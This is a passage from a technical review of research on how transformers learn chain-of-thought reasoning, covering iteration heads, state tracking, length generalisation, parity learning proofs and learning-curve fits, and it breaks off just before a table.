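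| 0 | 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |

The next subtraction gives 5, the position of the end-of-input marker. Fetching that marker could be what makes the model stop, though Cabannes and colleagues do not discuss this step.

The next input is always L positions before the latest state. If all sequences had the same length, a model could learn that distance and would not need to find the end-of-input marker. With mixed lengths, the distance varies, so the circuit needs a first layer to locate the marker.

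### Finding the circuit in trained models

Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and 128-dimensional hidden states. Their data contained 1,024 random sequences of each length from 1 to 32. In models trained on parity or copying, attention followed the predicted pattern. At every position after the end of the input, the first layer attended to the end-of-input marker and the second layer attended to the matching input. The pattern depended on the length of the sequence but hardly at all on the values in it.

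Attention maps alone do not show that these models depend on the predicted connections, so the researchers also measured accuracy with connections removed. Accuracy stayed perfect when they kept only the predicted connections, which are therefore sufficient. Removing either the first layer's attention to the marker or the second layer's attention to the input reduced accuracy to nearly random, so both are also necessary.

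One experiment tested whether the last feedforward block computes the update by training a model on copying and then retraining only that block on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy on parity in under 20 passes through the data. All its attention weights came from the copying task, so the same attention pattern must work for both tasks. In other settings the update was less localised, and the second layer's attention weights and the output matrix also contributed to it.

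### When the head appears during training

To track the head across many training runs, the researchers gave each attention layer a *peakiness score*. For the second layer, this is the share of written steps at which more than half of the attention falls on the correct input. If the weights on the correct input over four steps are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 0.75, because three of the four exceed 0.5.

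The researchers compared this score with test accuracy over 100 runs on sequences of up to 16 inputs. On the polynomial task, the head had formed after 200 passes through the data, and models learned the task fairly quickly. Parity took about 1,000 passes, and the score varied widely between runs. They think parity is harder to learn because it has many possible solutions, which pull the weights in different directions. For example, the order of the bits does not matter, so a model can also add them all up and check whether the total is odd.

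Accuracy and the head develop over the same period, but the curves are averages over 100 runs, so they cannot show which comes first in a single run. The intervention results are better evidence that accuracy depends on the head. Accuracy also rose in steps, with the models learning short sequences before long ones. Cabannes and colleagues had expected position subtraction to produce grokking in models with small position embeddings. They instead report that models with very small embeddings did not form the head when trained on parity.

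### Model size and other circuits

On the polynomial task, two-layer models with CoT clearly outperformed both two-layer models without it and one-layer models with it. Accuracy also fell as the hidden states got smaller. In small models, the first layer still found the end-of-input marker, but the second layer had trouble finding the right input. The subtraction seems to be the difficult step. With lengths up to 32, there are 528 combinations of marker position and current position, each of which the model has to match to one of 32 input positions. This is easier when the hidden states have more dimensions in which to keep the positions apart.

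Some small models learned to simplify the subtraction. Their first layer copied each input into the next position, so every second position held two inputs. The second layer then had to find only even-numbered positions. In a three-layer model with two heads per layer, the researchers found a similar circuit spread over several heads and layers.

Parity again allowed other solutions. A one-layer model learned to write correct parity chains, so it must have used a different circuit. With hidden states of 32 numbers and lengths up to 32, models without CoT did better than models with it, probably because adding up 32 bits is easier for such a small network than subtracting positions. So although training often finds the two-layer solution with an iteration head, not every task of this kind requires it.

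### Transfer between tasks

If the attention pattern does not depend on the task, learning it on an easy task should help with a harder one. Cabannes and colleagues trained models on the polynomial task for 200 passes and then switched to parity. The models began to use the existing head on parity within 30 more passes. Including the polynomial training, they learned parity in under 300 passes, compared with about 1,000 for models trained on parity alone.

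This saving could have other causes, since the first 200 passes may also have taught the models useful representations of position. The copying experiment is more direct evidence that the head transfers, because the researchers left the attention weights unchanged. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that training large language models on code and mathematics could help in the same way, by producing multi-step reasoning circuits that the models can reuse on other tasks, but they did not test this in a large model.

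### Where a larger model does the update

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder iterative task, *state tracking*, in the 12-layer version of GPT-2. The states and inputs were the 60 elements of a mathematical group, and each update combined the state and the input using the group's operation. The paper used three groups: addition modulo 60, the 60 even rearrangements of five objects (called A₅), and a group of intermediate difficulty.

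They also trained one-layer transformers with CoT on these groups, and those succeeded at lengths of up to 100, although one-layer models did poorly on the polynomial task. Here the researchers trained on one length at a time, so the distance to the next input was fixed, which would make the first layer of the iteration head unnecessary.

In the 12-layer model, they located the circuit by activation patching, a form of causal tracing that replaces the output of one feedforward block or attention head. The most important components were the first feedforward block at the position of the next input and the last few feedforward blocks at the position of the latest state. The final block alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Some attention heads carried the next input directly to the latest state, as the second layer of an iteration head does. Others first moved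 information about the inputs to the separator between inputs and states, for later steps to use.

The researchers then examined individual neurons. Of the 3,600 possible pairs of state and input, exactly 60 lead to any given next state. For each neuron, they compared the 60 pairs with the largest contribution to the 60 pairs for each state. In the last layer, 90.0% of neurons matched some state, but a match required only 12 of the 60 pairs to agree. All 60 agreed for just 15.5% of neurons.

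A second measure compared the sets of neurons that different inputs activated at the same step. The sets overlapped almost completely when two inputs led to the same state and hardly at all when they led to different states, giving an average score of 0.991 out of 1. Zhang, Du and colleagues conclude that the model contains a *finite state automaton*, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules.

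However, the researchers take the neuron activity as a sign that different steps can use different neurons. On average, 79.7% of the most active neurons in the last layer belonged to the correct state, but these were only 25.3% of all the neurons assigned to that state. The second figure may be low partly because of how many active neurons they counted. If their interpretation is right, the model has not learned a single update that it repeats unchanged, which could make it harder to extend the circuit to new steps.

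They also tested what happens when a written state is wrong. An error in an older state made almost no difference, but an error in the latest one reduced accuracy to 1.7%. In a group, the same input never takes two different states to the same next state, so a model that follows the written state should give the wrong answer in nearly all of these cases. The result confirms that the circuit depends on the latest token. Researchers have tested this dependence less directly for the two-hop circuit.

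Training the model on chains with such errors raised its accuracy to 89.6%. The model now got the true state from the hidden state one position earlier, where it had computed that state before the false token replaced it. When the researchers blocked attention to that position in the last layer, the correct next state was barely readable. A written token is therefore usually the link between steps, but a model can also learn to use a hidden state from an earlier step.

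### Chains longer than those in training

Cabannes and colleagues trained and tested on the same range of lengths, so their results do not show whether an iteration head works on longer sequences. It may not, because the models use learned position embeddings, and those for positions beyond the longest training sequence were never trained.

Zhang, Du and colleagues tested longer sequences directly. They removed the position embeddings, since models that had them showed almost no ability to handle new lengths. (A decoder-only model can still infer positions, because each token has a different number of tokens before it.) After training on lengths up to 20, accuracy fell quickly:

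| Length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with CoT | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a state forward internally, scored 1.00 at every length. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) found that small transformers trained with written chains solve A₅ problems at every length tested up to 128, so chain length itself is not the obstacle for transformers.

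In Zhang, Du and colleagues' transformer, the last-layer neurons became less accurate once a chain passed the trained length. When the chain was only slightly too long, their accuracy rose again in the last few steps, even though the model was failing. The researchers infer that activating the right neurons may not be the main problem. The model may instead fail to fetch the right input, but they did not test this.

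*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of when fetching holds up on longer chains. The researchers analysed a one-layer transformer without position embeddings on problems that name every state, such as *b = a + 2, c = b + 5, a = 3*, with addition modulo 6. The model writes *b = 5* and then *c = 4*. To continue from *b = 5*, it attends to the clause that uses *b*, so it doesn't need to count positions. When the researchers shuffled the clauses, attention still followed the names.

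Even with names, attention becomes diluted as the chain grows. Suppose each of the two relevant clauses (the latest state and the next action) gets a fixed multiple of the weight of each irrelevant clause. At the last step of a chain with L steps there are 2L − 2 irrelevant clauses, so the share of attention on the relevant ones would be:

| Steps in the chain | Irrelevant clauses | Share if relevant clauses get 1,000 times the weight | Share if they get 50 times the weight |
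|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 99.6% | 92.6% |
| 20 | 38 | 98.1% | 72.5% |
| 160 | 318 | 86.3% | 23.9% |

Both models might do well on five steps, but only the first has much chance at 160. Huang and colleagues argue that the algebra of the task determines how sharp attention becomes during training. They compare two cases:

- **Simply transitive actions.** Exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as in addition modulo 6. They prove that training on chains of one and two steps is enough to solve chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1.
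- **Permutations of the states.** Many actions lead from one state to another. With five states, 24 of the 120 permutations take state 2 to state 4. They prove that a model trained up to a given length can solve chains twice as long.

Their explanation for the difference is that attending to the wrong clause can still give the right answer if its action has the same effect, so training does little to correct the mistake and attention stays less focused. The second theorem guarantees success at double the length but does not rule out success at greater lengths, so the evidence for a limit comes mainly from experiments. When Huang and colleagues trained models on five-step chains, accuracy on addition modulo 6 stayed nearly perfect up to 160 steps, while accuracy on permutations of five states dropped much sooner.

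The explanation does not fully account for that gap. A randomly chosen action has the right effect with probability 1/6 in the addition task and 24/120, or 1/5, in the permutation task, so misleading clauses are almost equally common in both. The number of actions to learn also differs, 6 for addition and 120 for permutation, which may matter more. The attention measurements are mixed. On longer permutation chains, attention to the next action weakened, as the theory predicts, but on longer addition chains, attention to the latest state fell sharply with no visible loss of accuracy.

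Algebra cannot be the whole explanation. All three groups used by Zhang, Du and colleagues are simply transitive, meaning that exactly one element takes any state to any other, yet their model failed at 30 steps. The inputs in that task had no names, so the model had to find each one by its position. Extending a circuit to longer chains seems to require a way of finding the next input that works equally well at any distance.

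In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) find that transformers with standard position encodings and a fixed set of tokens cannot learn CoT that extends to longer chains for problems beyond TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is outside that class if a widely held conjecture is true. The limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem. The named states of Huang and colleagues meet this condition, because every step needs a new name. In Kraus and colleagues' experiments, adding such signpost tokens improved performance on longer chains.

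If the circuit works only on chains somewhat longer than those in training, further training can extend its range. Huang and colleagues trained a model on five-step permutation chains, had it write solutions to ten-step problems, and trained it on those solutions. They repeated this for 20 and 40 steps, and the final model was nearly perfect on chains of up to 160 steps. This works because each model is still accurate on chains twice as long as those it was trained on, so most of the solutions it writes for the next round are correct.

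## What has been proved: parity and error bounds

Some theorems about what a transformer can do prove only that suitable weights exist. The hand-built two-hop circuit is similar evidence, because its construction doesn't show that training would find it. A proof of which weights gradient descent reaches is more informative. Two ICLR 2025 papers give such proofs for *k-parity*, a task that is nearly impossible to learn from final answers but easy to learn from written steps.

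### The parity task

Each input has n bits. The answer is 1 if the sum of k particular bits is odd, and 0 if it is even. The same k bits count in every example, but the model has to find out which ones they are. (In the parity task of Cabannes and colleagues every bit counted, so the difficulty was fetching them in order.)

Suppose n is 5 and the secret bits are the second, third and fifth. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, those bits are 1, 0 and 1. Their sum is 2, so the answer is 0.

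Over all 32 possible inputs, each single bit equals the answer exactly half the time, and so does the parity of any pair of bits. A learner that has found two of the three secret bits therefore predicts the answer no better than one that has found none. It has to find all three, and there are 10 possible sets of three. With 30 bits and k = 15, there are about 155 million possible sets.

Now suppose the training text also contains the running parity after each secret bit:

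| Written token | Value | What the model has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of the first secret bit | 1 | Bit 2 |
| Parity of the first two | 1 | Bit 3, given the token before |
| Parity of all three (the answer) | 0 | Bit 5, given the token before |

The value changes between the first and second written tokens exactly when bit 3 is 1. Every other input bit matches the change only half the time, so a learner can identify bit 3 by checking five bits one at a time. With 30 bits and k = 15, this method takes at most 15 × 30 = 450 checks.

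### Why the final answer gives almost no signal

Gradient descent does not check sets one by one, but it has a related problem. Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain it with a theorem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. On random inputs, the parities of two different sets agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated. The theorem uses this to limit how much the gradient can depend on which set is the right one:

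variance of the gradient across possible secret sets ≤ F² / (number of possible sets)

Here F bounds the typical size of the gradient of the model's output. For n = 64 and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible secret sets. If F is 1, the gradient for the secret set typically differs from the average over all sets by less than one part in a billion, so gradient descent makes almost the same updates whichever set is the secret one.

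That calculation uses the loss over all possible inputs. In a training set of N examples, different parities correlate by chance, by roughly 1/√N, which is 0.003 for 100,000 examples. Kim and Suzuki therefore prove a separate lower bound for finite training sets. They assume that k grows in proportion to n, and that an adversary adds a small error to each gradient the learner receives. Whenever the true gradient is close enough to the average over all possible secret sets, the adversary returns that average instead, which reveals nothing about the secret. With exponentially many examples, an algorithm that requests only polynomially many such gradients does no better than one that always outputs zero, halfway between the two possible answers. With polynomially many examples, the guarantee is weaker.

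The adversary is a strong assumption. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, solves parity from about n examples in about n³ operations because it can compare examples with each other. Kim and Suzuki point out that neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can therefore solve parity in polynomial time, as Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020. The lower bound limits what a model can learn from averaged and slightly wrong gradients, so it does not prove that every way of training on final answers must fail.

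### What one gradient step does to attention

For their positive results, Kim and Suzuki arrange the written steps as a tree. They represent each bit as −1 or 1, so the parity of a set is the product of its members. In their example with 16 input bits, of which k = 8 are secret, the first written token is x₁x₄, the product of two secret bits. The model writes four such products, multiplies them in pairs to get two more, and multiplies those to get the answer. It writes seven tokens in total, or k − 1 in general.

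Their transformer has one layer and one attention head, and nearly everything in it is fixed except where each position attends. Attention depends only on position. The feedforward block applies a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If the head puts half its attention on x₁ and half on x₄, it outputs their average, which is 0 when they differ and ±1 when they agree. Applying φ to that average gives their product. The model only has to learn which two earlier tokens to multiply for each token it writes.

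The first positive theorem uses *teacher forcing*, which means that during training the model receives the correct earlier steps instead of its own. Attention starts out uniform. If n is large and the number of training examples is at least of order n^(2+ε) for some ε > 0, then a single gradient step is enough to learn the parity with high probability, whatever the secret set is. The result holds even with small adversarial errors in the gradient. At test time, the model writes the whole chain itself.

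The step works because φ(z) is approximately −1 + cz² near zero, where c is a constant and z is the average that attention produces. Squaring this average gives a sum that includes the product of every pair of tokens. For the first written token, the product of x₁ and x₄ matches the target in every example, so its contributions to the gradient add up, while those of unrelated pairs have random signs and mostly cancel.

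The gradient is then of order 1/n² at the two correct positions and smaller elsewhere. A very large learning rate, of order n^(2+ε/16), magnifies the difference. After the update, the two correct positions each get close to half the attention, and the others share an exponentially small remainder. This happens at every written position at once, because teacher forcing makes each one a separate problem about a pair of tokens.

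This result concerns what gradient descent learns, but in a network designed for the task. The training data also supplies the tree, so the model does not have to discover how to break the problem up. Chain-of-thought training takes one step. With at least n^(11+ε) examples and the same gradient errors, answer-only training provably needs more than about n^(ε/4) steps, which is about ten when ε is 1 and n is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. This lower bound becomes exponential only when the number of examples does.

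### Learning from its own written steps

Kim and Suzuki's other positive theorem covers training without teacher forcing. The model continues from its own earlier steps, so an error in one product carries into everything computed from it. The loss still compares every generated token with the correct one, so the model has as many intermediate targets as with teacher forcing.

In this setting, log₂ k updates are enough, or five for k = 32. The proof needs several additions to the model:

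- Each level of the tree attends only to the levels below it.
- The model also processes random inputs without labels. An untrained level outputs nearly −1 on all of them, and a filter then blanks out the levels that depend on it.
- Training rounds the attention parameters to whole numbers after every update.

The first update teaches the model to multiply pairs of input bits. The second teaches it to multiply those products, and so on up the tree. The theorem therefore predicts a series of training phases, one for each level. The phases follow the order in which the finished model computes, because a level gets no useful training signal until the one below it works.

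Kim and Suzuki also trained networks on 64-bit inputs with ordinary small learning rates, using 100,000 examples and 350 passes through the data. These are the results for k = 32:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | No learning; attention stays nearly uniform |
| All steps as targets, model continues from its own steps, no filter | Errors on the steps fall, but the final answer stays at chance and training becomes unstable |
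| All steps as targets, with teacher forcing | Solves the task |
| All steps as targets, model continues from its own steps, with the filter | Solves the task one level at a time |

The answer-only network also ran its layer k − 1 times before answering, which was enough for the full computation. A deeper network did no better. The network trained with the steps as targets, but without teacher forcing or a filter, also failed on the final answer.

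### How many examples training needs

Kim and Suzuki count gradient steps, while *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how many examples a transformer needs. It uses running parities, as in the five-bit example, and proves three theorems about a simplified transformer with fewer than about nk parameters.

| Written steps | What the theorem concerns | Result |
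|---|---|---|
| No | What is possible | Some setting of the weights of a one-layer network solves k-parity perfectly |
| No | What training learns | Doing better than chance takes a number of examples exponential in k |
| Yes | What training learns | A one-layer network reaches perfect accuracy from roughly n examples, up to logarithmic factors |

Together, the first two results show that a network can be large enough to solve the task and still have no realistic chance of learning it from final answers alone.

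Their lower bound relies on limited memory and does not need an adversary. One example gives almost no information about the secret set, so a learner has to combine many, and a network that stores less than about nk bits during training cannot retain enough of them. The bound applies when training goes through the data a fixed number of times, and leaves open what happens after hundreds of passes.

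### From sparse dependence to sparse attention

With running parities, each written token depends on just the token before it and one input bit. Wen and colleagues call this *sparse dependence*, and their proof shows how it produces *sparse attention*, in which nearly all the weight falls on a single token. Training goes through three phases:

1. The feedforward weights at each written position become correlated with the one input bit that helps to predict the next token.
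2. That correlation gives the attention weights a gradient towards the same bit. Attention moves there almost completely, to within 1/n⁸ of the full weight.
3. The feedforward block learns to combine the bit with the current parity.

If the only target is the final answer and k is greater than 1, the process cannot start, because no single input bit correlates with the target.

The proof needs only a constant number of updates, but it fixes the embeddings and output weights and starts the network from a particular state. It also applies only when k is roughly between n/log⁵n and n/log⁴n. No whole number falls in that range when n = 30, so experiments of that size can show the same pattern but do not test the theorem.

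Those experiments used standard GPT-2-style networks with one to four layers and one to four heads, on 30-bit inputs with k from 1 to 4. Every batch was new, and Wen and colleagues counted the examples a network saw before it first reached perfect accuracy, up to a limit of 10 million. That number grew exponentially with k without written steps and far more slowly with them. Four values of k are few for establishing exponential growth, but results on 100-bit inputs point the same way. On these longer inputs, a network with one layer and one head learned with written steps at every k they tried, from 20 to 100, but without them it hit the example limit before learning once k reached 4.

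To follow attention during training, they measured its *normalised entropy*:

entropy of the attention weights / log(number of tokens available)

The value is 1 if a head attends equally to every token and 0 if it attends to only one. With eight tokens available, a head that splits its attention evenly between two of them scores 1/3. For each head, Wen and colleagues took the lowest value at any position in the sequence and averaged it over test examples.

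They plotted this curve for a four-layer, four-head network on 30 bits with k = 3. Accuracy jumped as entropy fell sharply, whether or not the training text contained written steps, but both changes happened earlier with the steps.

Since the two changes happen together, the plot doesn't show which causes which. Wen and colleagues got better evidence from a slower run, in which they trained the same kind of network without written steps on 20-bit inputs with k = 6, repeatedly reusing 50,000 examples. The loss stayed on a plateau while entropy kept falling. Once all the heads were sparse, the loss dropped and test accuracy jumped to 100%. So attention began changing before performance did. Cabannes and colleagues disabled iteration heads to see whether accuracy depended on them, but Wen and colleagues did not do this for the sparse heads.

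Repeated training also shows how much the lower bound depends on the limit on passes. With 10,000 examples, about 1% of all 20-bit inputs, most of the networks tested without written steps reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes, compared with 5 passes when training included written steps.

When the training set had a million examples instead of 50,000, the network failed to learn and entropy stayed high. Kim and Suzuki's analysis suggests a possible reason. Chance correlations between parities are larger in a smaller training set, and they give the gradient some information about the secret. Neither paper tests this explanation.

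Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Qwen2-7B, a 2024 language model, by giving it school mathematics problems followed either by a worked solution or by the answer alone. Attention entropy was lower with the worked solutions. Part of this difference may come from the measure, which takes the minimum over all positions, because a longer text has more positions where a low value can occur. They also compared Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-Math-7B, a version trained further on mathematics. This comparison avoids the problem because both models received the same text. The mathematics model had lower entropy, but its extra training differed in more ways than the presence of written steps.

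### An error bound for out-of-distribution questions

Parity has no stored facts, and its training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so neither set of theorems explains why CoT models answer the Lima question when answer-only models do not. Yao and colleagues offer a theoretical account of that result. They derive an upper bound on *generalisation error*, which is the average loss on test questions minus the average loss on training questions.

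The bound uses *KL divergence*, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

It is zero if the two are identical, and infinite if P gives some probability to an outcome that Q rules out. Let α be the share of test questions that are OOD, N the number of training examples, and R a number that reflects how widely the loss varies. The first theorem states:

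error ≤ √( (2R²/N) × [(1 − α)D_ID + αD_OOD] )

D_ID and D_OOD are the divergences between the correct answers to each type of test question and the answers in the training data. Yao and colleagues assume that D_ID goes to zero with enough training. For CoT models, they then replace D_OOD with the sum of two terms:

D_OOD ≤ D(written step) + D(answer, given the written step)

On the Lima question, the first term covers the step from *Lima, capital-of, located-in* to *Peru*, and the second covers the step from there to *South America*. Yao and colleagues argue that CoT training makes both terms small because the model has learned both steps, and that answer-only training leaves D_OOD large because the test combines facts in new ways.

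The second half of this argument does not follow. The error can be small even when its upper bound is large, and an infinite upper bound gives no information about the error. Proving that answer-only models must fail would require a lower bound, like those for parity.

The half about CoT models also has a problem. The theorem defines its divergences by the distribution of the training data, which training a model does not change. That data contains no two-hop question about Lima, so it doesn't determine the distribution of written steps for that question. Saying that the distribution is close to *Peru* assumes that what holds for the other questions also holds for this one, which is the generalisation the theorem was supposed to explain.

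Replacing the training distribution with the model's predictions would make the split correct. Each question has only one correct chain, so the two terms would become −log p(*Peru*) and −log p(*South America*, given *Peru*). These are the two terms of the CoT loss on the test question, so the split would only restate the test loss.

The inequality also shows that splitting D_OOD never tightens the bound. Suppose Chile is in the data too, and for the Lima question the training distribution gives *Peru* and *Chile* a probability of 1/2 each. Both countries are in South America, so the final answer is certain and D_OOD is zero, but the term for the written step is log 2, or 0.69. If both terms on the right are close to zero, D_OOD must be too. By the first theorem, an answer-only model with the same training distribution would then generalise just as well.

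The factor 1/N also looks doubtful. In the proof, Yao and colleagues compare averages over N examples but use the divergence for a single example. For N independent examples, the divergence is N times as large, which would cancel the 1/N.

A rough calculation shows that this matters. Yao and colleagues treat the bridge entity as uniformly distributed when a model trains on answers alone. If the final answer is then uniform over 2,000 entities, D_OOD is log 2,000, or 7.6. Take the share of wrong answers as the loss, for which R is at most 1/2, and a test made up only of OOD questions. With the 313,600 training examples of the main experiment, the bound is

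√(2 × 0.25 × 7.6 / 313,600) ≈ 0.0035.

An answer-only model that has fitted its training data should therefore get at least 99.6% of OOD questions right, but in the experiments it got none right. Without the factor 1/N, the bound is 1.9, which is uninformative because the share of wrong answers cannot exceed 1.

Yao and colleagues add a version of the bound for noisy training data, which rises with the share of wrong targets. This version does not distinguish between kinds of noise, so it cannot explain their most striking result on noise, that wrong bridge entities do far more damage than wrong final answers.

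None of these bounds accounts for layers, attention or gradient descent, so they don't establish what a transformer can represent or what gradient descent learns. Networks with repeated layers can learn to answer out-of-distribution questions from the same answer-only data on which ordinary networks fail, so the data alone can't explain the failure.

### Continuing beyond the steps in training

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyse what happens when a model has to write more steps than it saw in training. Their task is linear regression. Each problem gives the model L examples of inputs with D numbers and asks for the D weights that relate inputs to outputs. The correct chain consists of K steps of gradient descent on that problem, starting from zero, and each written step is an improved estimate of the weights. (Gradient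 descent is here the procedure that the model has to imitate, as well as a common way of training models.)

The model is a single layer of *linear attention*, which leaves out the step that makes attention weights add up to one. Takanami and Pehlevan fix most of it, so that it computes

next estimate = s + (1/L) X(XᵀAs + ηy).

Here, s is the current estimate, X and y are the example inputs and outputs, and η is the step size. The model learns only A, a D × D matrix. If A equals −η times the identity matrix, the model performs gradient descent exactly and can continue for any number of steps.

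Whether the model learns the exact rule depends largely on whether training supplies enough equations to determine the D² entries of A. When L is larger than D, each transition between estimates supplies D equations, except the first in each chain, which starts from zero and so doesn't involve A. With M training problems, the model learns the rule if M(K − 1) is greater than D. For D = 100, more than 100 problems with two-step chains are enough, or more than 25 with five-step chains. When L is smaller than D, each transition supplies only L equations, so the requirement rises to M(K − 1) > D²/L.

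Their main result describes the error after many more steps than in training, for large D and a small step size:

| Examples per problem | Amount of chain training, M(K − 1) | Error as the model keeps writing steps |
|---|---|---|
| More than D | Above D | Same as true gradient descent |
| More than D | Below D | Grows with the square of the number of steps |
| Fewer than D | Above D²/L | Same as true gradient descent |
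| Fewer than D | Somewhat below D²/L | Stays bounded |
| Fewer than D | Lower | Grows exponentially |
| Fewer than D | Lowest | Grows with the square of the number of steps |

Squared error grows quadratically in directions where the model has learned no correction, because every step adds the same amount to the estimate. If the model has learned a wrong correction in some direction, each step can multiply the existing error there by a factor above one. Extra training can make long chains worse in this way when each problem has few examples, because a model with a little more training starts to use its own previous estimate but uses it wrongly.

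Takanami and Pehlevan call these regions phases, as physicists do with ice and water. Each is a range of settings for the training data, and a model does not pass through them during training. Their theory describes the matrix A that minimises the training loss, not how training reaches it, so it does not predict stages of training. It still applies to the result of training, because the loss has a single minimum once they add a small penalty on A.

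They also trained all the attention weights in two less restricted models, one with linear attention and one with standard attention. Both used D = 32, L = 24 and two-step chains. In both models, long chains became much less accurate at intermediate amounts of training data and then stable at larger amounts. The boundary between the two kinds of growth was fairly clear with linear attention but not with standard attention, where the effect of an error can change from one step to the next.

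In this set-up, the current estimate always has its own place in the input, and the model does not see earlier estimates. The model never has to find the next input, the step where the 12-layer state-tracking model probably went wrong on longer chains. In the theory, long chains can still fail if the model has learned a slightly wrong update, even though it reads the right input every time.

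## Learning curves on four tasks, and whether they show grokking

The proofs for parity and linear regression do not cover tasks that depend on stored facts, so evidence about how training proceeds on those tasks comes from accuracy curves. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) measures these curves for four tasks, with and without CoT supervision, and describes the result as grokking that CoT speeds up. But the paper fits curves only to OOD accuracy, and grokking also depends on when a model has fitted its training data.

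### Results on the four tasks

Pengmei and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network for up to 200,000 steps, with 256 examples per step. To illustrate the tasks, suppose the toy dataset gives each city an invented size: 12 for Paris, 17 for Berlin and 9 for Lima.

- Comparison: name the largest (or smallest) of several cities. With CoT, the model writes their sizes first, as in *12, 17, 9, Berlin*.
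- Sorting: list the cities from smallest to largest. With CoT, the model first writes each city with its size.
- Intersection: name the only entity that has certain values for several attributes. With CoT, the model first lists the entities that meet each condition.
- Composition: answer a two-hop question, with the bridge entity first in the CoT version.

They split the data by entity, whereas Yao and colleagues split it by fact. A tenth of the 1,000 entities appear in training only in single facts, and the OOD questions involve only those entities. The composition task has only 20 relations, so at a ratio of 12.6 nearly every pair should occur in training. The test is small, since the 100 OOD entities yield only about 400 two-hop questions.

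The table gives OOD accuracy at a ratio of 12.6. Accuracy on ID questions was 1.00 in every case.

| Task | Answers, answer-only training | Answers, CoT | Written steps, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 3 entities | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sorting, 3 entities | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Sorting, 4 entities | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Composition, 2 hops | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intersection, 2 conditions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
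| Intersection, 3 conditions | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

Chain-of-thought (CoT) training has the largest effect on composition, where the CoT model generalised within 3,000 steps, close to the 4,000 that Yao and colleagues' model needed for in-distribution questions. Comparison barely needs written steps, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a network can look up the values in parallel.

The sorting score is the fraction of entities in the right place. A model that wrote the three entities in random order would score 0.33, so the answer-only model's score of 0.18 means that it often named entities that were not in the question.

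CoT does not help every architecture. The accuracy of a same-sized Mamba network (a state-space model without attention) stayed near zero on OOD comparison questions with or without CoT.

On intersection, the CoT model usually listed the right candidates but then failed to name the entity common to all the lists. Pengmei and colleagues tried several orders for the written steps, and none helped. When the model had to count the overlap before listing the candidates, it almost always got the steps wrong as well.

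They attribute the failure to the complexity of the task, but the test may also be responsible. With 100 attributes and 51 possible values, there are only 5,100 conditions, and at this ratio each would appear in hundreds of training questions, so the model could have memorised the full list of entities that meet each condition. Each list has about 20 entities, so a random pick from one list would be right about 5% of the time, more often than the model was with two conditions. The model may have done worse than this because every intersection answer in training was an ID entity, whereas every answer in the test is an OOD entity. If the perfect ID score comes from unseen questions, the model can find intersections and only fails to do so for OOD entities.

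### A logistic curve in the logarithm of training steps

To summarise each run, Pengmei and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to OOD accuracy:

accuracy(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

Here t is the training step, L is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, t₀ is the step at which accuracy reaches half of L, and k is the steepness of the rise. An equivalent form is L / (1 + (t₀/t)ⁿ), where n = k / 2.303.

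For sorting three entities with CoT at a ratio of 3.6, the fit gives L = 0.887, k = 5.67 and t₀ = 86,000. The fitted accuracy is 0.14 at 43,000 steps, 0.44 at 86,000 and 0.75 at 172,000. It rises from 10% to 90% of the ceiling L between about 35,000 and 210,000 steps. This rise takes several times as many steps as the period before it, although it looks sudden on a logarithmic axis.

On the comparison task, the model starts improving much sooner with CoT. When it has to name the largest of three entities at a ratio of 3.6, it reaches half its ceiling after 16,000 steps with CoT and 120,000 without it. At a ratio of 12.6, it takes 12,000 steps with CoT and 65,000 without it.

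The fits by Pengmei and colleagues do not support their further claim that CoT gives a higher ceiling in all conditions. At the ratio of 12.6, the ceiling is 0.948 with CoT and 0.993 without it. On the fitted curve, the answer-only model's accuracy is about 0.90 and still rising when training stops, so longer training might close the gap on this task. The ceilings are uncertain when a model is still improving at the end of training. One of them is 1.052, an impossible accuracy, and two fitted values of t₀ lie beyond the last training step.

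### The analogy with chemical reactions

Pengmei and colleagues compare learning to a chemical reaction that has to cross an energy barrier. Under the Arrhenius equation, the rate of a reaction is proportional to e^(−barrier/temperature). In their analogy, harder questions raise the barrier, a higher composed-to-atomic ratio raises the temperature, and CoT acts as a catalyst that replaces one high barrier with two lower ones.

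They calculate the rate of learning from the fitted curve (this is different from the optimiser's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update):

rate = k / (t₀ × L × ln 10)

For the sorting example above, this is 5.67 / (86,000 × 0.887 × 2.303), or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per step. The next table gives the fits for sorting with CoT. The last column leaves L out of the formula, based on a second version of the growth equation in the paper's appendix.

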